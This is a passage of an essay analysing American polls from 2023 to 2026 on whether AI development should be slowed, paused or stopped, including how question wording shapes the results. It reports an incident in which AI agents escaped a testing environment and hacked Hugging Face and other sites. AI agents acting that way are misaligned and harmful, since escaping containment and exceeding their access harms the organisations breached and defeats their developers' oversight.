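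There is also little good evidence on whether people want the very long lives that Bostrom's result depends on. A reader of *My hobby running deranged surveys* noticed that living forever in perfect health was much more popular than the survey's other proposals for transforming human life. The reader suspected this was because the question asked what respondents wanted for themselves, and wondered whether they would also think the world better if everyone had the option. Someone could want to live for centuries and still dread a world in which nobody died.

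Some people who follow AI risk believe that a large majority of the public would endorse a rule like "people should be extremely cautious about any technology with at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction." Others reply that most people would agree with the rule as stated but might change their minds once they knew how much AI could improve their lives. They point out that "extremely cautious" could mean anything from regulation to a complete ban, and that governments advised by experts have so far tried to encourage innovation as well as safety. They also note that many people who tell pollsters they are wary of genetically modified food eat it without much concern.

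The sceptics are right that the rule leaves out the benefits, and that people can agree with it without being committed to a ban. The comparison with food is weaker, because shoppers who worry about genetically modified food can often buy something else, while nobody could avoid a superintelligence. People who eat genetically modified food have also usually seen others do so safely for years. Finally, people may judge a death caused by AI more harshly than a death from old age, just as people in the experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe were especially averse to harm from a vaccine.

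A fair survey would need to describe both the benefits of AI and how long a 1% limit on risk could delay them. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year, it will take about 76 years to reach 1%, and by then most people now alive will be dead. If it falls by 20% a year, the wait is less than 18 years. Many people might insist on the limit if the wait were 18 years but hesitate if it were 76, especially if they were old or ill.

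## Whether Americans want AI slowed, paused or stopped

In three polls from September 2026, more Americans wanted to slow or pause AI development than wanted it simply to continue. The share who wanted a pause or a stop varied widely, mainly because the pollsters offered different choices.

### Three polls in two weeks

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an online community for sharing AI software. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that agents from large technology firms also breached the websites of other companies, research institutions and several government agencies. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,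 then called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the idea because he wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence.

In the first poll, from the news site Politico, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

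CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults a day after Politico's poll ended. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In the last of the three polls, the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults and found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

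A fourth poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, overlapped with Quinnipiac's. It asked about the current speed of AI development rather than what should happen next. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported the results on 8 October.

| Poll (September 2026) | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 | Pause, because AI is "good enough" and a pause would reduce risks; or continue, because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
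| CBS News, 16–18 | Included slowing down and stopping completely | Most wanted to slow down, very few to stop |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 | Four options, including stopping "until their safety can be evaluated" and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 23% another option or no opinion |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Nearly half of the people in Politico's poll wanted a pause, 30% of those in Quinnipiac's wanted a stop, and hardly anyone in CBS News' poll did. The same public could produce all three results. Suppose that out of 100 people, five want AI development to end for good, 25 want it to stop until someone has checked that AI is safe, 45 want it to go more slowly, and 25 want something else or have no view. If a pollster asks whether to slow AI down or stop it completely, only five choose stopping. If the pollster offers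 a stop until safety can be evaluated, 30 choose it. If the only choices are pausing and continuing, the 45 who want slower development must pick one or say they don't know. If 18 of them join the 30 who want a stop in choosing the pause, it gets 48.

Politico's wording also combines two views that don't always go together, that AI is already good enough and that it is dangerous. The 48% therefore leaves out some people who fear AI but still want it to improve, for example to find cancer earlier, and includes some who see little danger but are content with today's chatbots.

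A different problem with the option to stop in Quinnipiac's poll is that nobody knows how long the stop would last. Companies already test their systems before releasing them, so one respondent might imagine a stop of a few weeks while another imagines decades.

A stricter condition got more support a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both, which is reasonable if they preferred either policy to the current one. Respondents therefore didn't have to choose between a pause and slower development, whereas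 Quinnipiac's poll made them choose between a stop and slower development. This probably explains much of the difference between the two-thirds support for a pause and the 30% support for a stop.

Most people in the institute's survey also expected companies to develop superhuman AI anyway, so some of those who wanted a pause can't have expected one to succeed. Half thought that developers of less advanced "Expert-level" AI would use minimal safeguards.

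### Support for slowing down before the break-ins

The preference for slower development is at least three years old. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI down and only 8% wanted to speed it up, in the July 2023 AI Policy Institute/YouGov poll that also asked about the CAIS statement. Earlier in 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, 71% of Americans told YouGov and The Economist that AI was moving too quickly, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. The 64% in the AP-NORC poll is lower than either figure. The polls used different questions and samples, so this isn't evidence that support fell, but there is little sign of a surge in support for slowing down after the summer.

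Quinnipiac asked one question in the same way before and after the break-ins. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. Most of the rise in pessimism about AI in daily life had therefore happened by the spring, when the main complaints were about jobs and education.

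Fear of extinction may have followed a different course, since an AI agent that hacks into a company makes loss of control easier to imagine without changing how anyone uses a chatbot at work. Quinnipiac's earlier polls don't settle this. In May 2023, 54% said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). That 54% can't be compared directly with the 73% in September 2026, because the 2023 question made people who saw both a threat and a benefit choose between them, while the 2026 question asked only whether they were concerned about a potential threat.

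Other surveys suggest that feelings about AI have become stronger. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults.

### Fear of people compared with fear of AI

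Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% were more concerned about human misuse and 33% about autonomous agents, while 12% had no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. CBS News similarly found that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

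The summer's biggest AI story, however, was about agents that attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. People may find human wrongdoing easier to imagine because they have more experience of dishonest people than of dangerous machines. Some may also have seen the break-in as a human failure, because OpenAI had built a testing environment that failed to contain its agents. Quinnipiac's question doesn't obviously cover carelessness, where nobody means any harm but the AI does something its makers failed to prevent. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 86% of voters believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

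Respondents had to choose between two dangers, so the 33% doesn't measure how many people fear loss of control. It may exclude people who fear both but chose the other danger, and include people who are barely worried about either.

For the 52%, human fallibility is a reason for restraint, because fallible people can do more harm with a more powerful tool. In the break-even formula, human recklessness increases both q, the danger of going without AI, and p, the danger of building it.

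Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself this century without advanced AI, and that AI could cut this to 4% if it went well. Building AI then improves humanity's odds only if the risk of AI itself causing a catastrophe is below 0.06/0.96, or about 6.3%. If she puts the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 3% and ignores misuse, building AI improves the odds. If she adds a separate 5% chance that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe, the total risk from AI rises to about 7.9%, and building it makes the odds worse. She still thinks the background risk is high because of her low opinion of humanity, but that opinion no longer gives her a reason to build AI.

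A supporter of the survival version could answer that a superintelligence might refuse to help people do terrible things. But its makers would then have to let it disobey people, and everyone else would have to trust its judgement about when to do so, since it might also overrule people who are right. An AI that always obeys its owner stays under human control, but a murderous owner could use it to kill. Designers can look for something in between, such as an AI that refuses to help with a short list of atrocities and otherwise does what it's told. However, someone who can't be trusted with an obedient AI may be able to remove those limits.

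Misuse and loss of control also call for different safeguards. A government that is mainly worried about misuse can restrict who gets access to powerful AI or ban its export. Neither measure would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test that the agents' own developer was running. To prevent loss of control, companies have to contain and check a system before they let it act, even if no outsider ever uses it. Slower development leaves more time for both kinds of work, which may be why many people with different fears support it.

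Some of the evidence that Americans favor caution concerns the misuse of AI. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports on a June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. In the question, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents could choose it without considering that AI might act on its own.

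### Little trust in the people in charge

Distrust of AI companies may make people more worried about misuse and more likely to want a slower pace. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and only 3% had a lot. By contrast, most people in the Global Dialogues trusted the companies' chatbots.

The distrust extends to both political parties. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters published by the campaign group Demand Progress in December 2025, only 18% of Republicans, 9% of independents and 8% of Democrats trusted technology companies to prioritize safety enough, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Demand Progress wants stricter rules for these companies, but its results are in line with Quinnipiac's. In July 2023, 82% of voters said they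 didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. People can believe such a warning without trusting the executive who gives it. If he thinks his product might kill everyone and keeps developing it, they have a good reason to want someone else in charge.

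Americans don't have much faith in the government to handle AI, but most think it has regulated AI too little. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of the way Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, according to Pointer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March 2026 that 65% of American citizens thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Rutgers University found that 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to encourage innovation.

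People can, without contradiction, distrust politicians and still want them to regulate AI. Similarly, a customer may think badly of both a bank and its regulator but still prefer a regulated bank, perhaps because she expects them to make different mistakes or hopes that each will expose the other's.

Quinnipiac found even more support for independent safety standards. 86% would require AI companies to meet them, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The word "independent" probably helps, because respondents can imagine a body that answers to neither the companies nor a party they dislike. They might disagree more once someone had to appoint its members. A December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, asked who should regulate AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with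 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. About a tenth wanted no regulation. Six in ten therefore chose some part of government, but they were divided over which part.

In these answers, Americans respond to untrustworthy people by asking for more human supervision. They don't ask for AI to take over, which is what the error-rate version of the argument from human fallibility would suggest. A researcher quoted by Rutgers University said people were somewhat comfortable with AI having a role in decisions, "just not letting it make the final call."

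Evidence from other countries is older and concerns regulation more than pace. In a 17-country study by the accounting firm KPMG, which Axios reported in 2023, 71% of people thought AI regulation was necessary. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI was 86% in China, 70% in India, 60% in Singapore, 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in the UK. In a separate survey, 62% of British adults wanted laws and regulations on the use of AI. None of these figures measures support for a pause.

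### Why people want AI development to continue

CBS News found that most Americans think the country needs AI to be competitive and has to outpace China. Many also expect AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and some expect it to make ordinary tasks easier. These are the main reasons very few want to stop AI completely.

People seem to give competition with China less weight than safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

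Several polls have asked Americans to choose between caution and speed in developing AI, including those reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Their questions gave different reasons for moving quickly.

| Poll | Cautious choice | Fast choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country building powerful AI: 50% | Build it as fast as possible to outpace China: 23% |
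| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs come later: 77% | Develop it quickly, even at the price of mistakes: 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage the risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Safety matters more: 81% | Staying at the forefront of innovation matters more: 14% |

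These results probably exaggerate people's willingness to fall behind. "Careful" and "safety" sound good to almost everyone, and few people would choose mistakes. As reported, none of the questions describes what the United States would lose if China got ahead. Respondents might answer differently if they were told that China could use its lead to win a war.

People can also want both caution and a lead over China. If the United States is well ahead, it can slow down a little and still finish first. Both countries could also slow down together. The most popular choice in the June 2024 poll was to prevent any country from building powerful AI. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke about the AP-NORC poll, objected to the argument that "we have to do it" because China is building AI.

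The argument about China and the survival version both start from conflict between people, but AI would rescue humanity from its conflicts only in the survival version. A person could accept the argument about China, that a rival shouldn't get AI first, and still wish nobody would build superintelligence.

Someone who opposes an American pause might still think the danger from AI is high. Suppose he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if the United States and China both race, 2% if both pause and 9% if only the United States pauses. By his estimates, an American pause alone would lower the risk by only one percentage point, and China would take the lead. He might reasonably oppose that pause and strongly support a treaty. A poll whose only question is whether development should continue would group him with people who think AI is harmless.

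Hopes for medicine are closer to Bostrom's case for superintelligence, but people who want new treatments needn't accept a large risk of extinction to get them. They may be thinking of software that helps design drugs rather than a superintelligence that cures ageing, and slower AI development would only delay that software.

Some people who don't ask for a stop may think one is impossible. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver also quoted in the Los Angeles Times article, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks and mentioned the Terminator films. But he felt he could do nothing to control AI, and said "It's going to evolve." Daniel Colson, head of the AI Policy Institute, likewise told TIME that people don't see stopping AI as an option but are unwilling to give companies free rein. A poll that counts only those who want to stop AI will miss people like Theusch, who dislike where it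 is heading but have given up on preventing it.

The reasons CBS News reports don't include human fallibility, and searches found no other poll that offered human error, war or self-destruction as a reason to continue. Some respondents may still hold the view, since someone who expects AI to prevent a nuclear war could have chosen to continue in Politico's poll because of AI's "benefits". But only 31% chose to continue, so no more than 31% could both accept the survival version of the argument and want development to continue without a pause. The real share is probably much smaller, because medicine, economic growth and convenience are more familiar benefits.

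### Whether people who see more risk want more restraint

People who see AI as riskier tend to be more supportive of restraining it, but the link is weak. Politico's poll has the clearest subgroup results, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives more of them, broken down by 2024 presidential vote.

| | Voted for Harris | Voted for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% |
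| Almost certain that it will | 17% | 17% |
| Pause development | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 28% | 40% |
| Don't know | 13% | 16% |

Harris voters saw more risk than Trump voters, by ten points, and were more likely to want a pause, by 14 points. With subgroups this size, the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance. The two groups were equally likely to think the destruction of humanity almost certain, and most of the gap in perceived risk was among people who called the risk "significant" (26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters).

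The partisan gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Disagreement about the danger probably doesn't fully explain the 22-point gap. Republicans were also more likely to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important. By late September, a Republican president had spent weeks opposing a slowdown, so some respondents may have been defending or criticising him. But CBS News found that views on AI didn't closely follow party or age.

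In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of younger people and 60% of older people thought AI was moving too fast. Fear of losing jobs may not explain the difference, because a May survey by CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, although most younger people did expect it. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to remove the worry. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

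Comparisons between groups can't show that individuals who see more risk want more restraint, because groups differ in other ways. In a 2024 study of 18 AI risks by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, American voters considered the risks both more likely and more serious than AI experts did, and also wanted slower development. That fits the idea that perceived risk drives policy preferences. But many experts earn their living working on AI, which could make them both less worried and less keen to slow down.

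The overall percentages also show that some people who saw a risk from AI didn't choose a pause. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of adults saw such a risk but didn't choose the pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were very concerned about human survival but only 30% would stop development until its safety can be evaluated, so at least 8% were very concerned but chose something else. Most of those people may well have chosen to slow down.

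People can also want restraint without fearing for human survival. A quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI threatening human survival. Since 86% supported independent safety standards, at least 11% of adults, or at least four in ten of that quarter, must have supported the standards too. They could have been thinking of fraud, privacy or faulty products.

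General views about AI may influence support for slowing it more than fear of extinction does. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, optimists about AI were the most opposed to a pause. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects, and that concern about jobs was especially pronounced among those who want the government to restrict AI. Some people may therefore report a high risk of extinction and favor slowing down because they already dislike AI, perhaps because of their job. If so, convincing them that extinction is unlikely might not change their minds about slowing down.

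A large risk can also seem too remote to act on. In the poll that Jain described, few of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause extinction named AI as a top issue. People who rarely think about a danger can still tell a pollster they want companies to slow down, because saying so requires no sacrifice. They may be less willing to vote for a candidate on that basis, or to give up a tool they use at work.

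Politico's published results do not show how many people saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and still wanted development to continue. The share could be anywhere from zero to 31% of adults. The 31% who wanted development to continue may all have seen such a risk, but they could also all be among the 37% who saw less than a moderate risk or gave no estimate. Only a count of how individuals answered both questions would show the actual share, and pollsters would also have to ask those who saw the risk why they thought it was worth taking.
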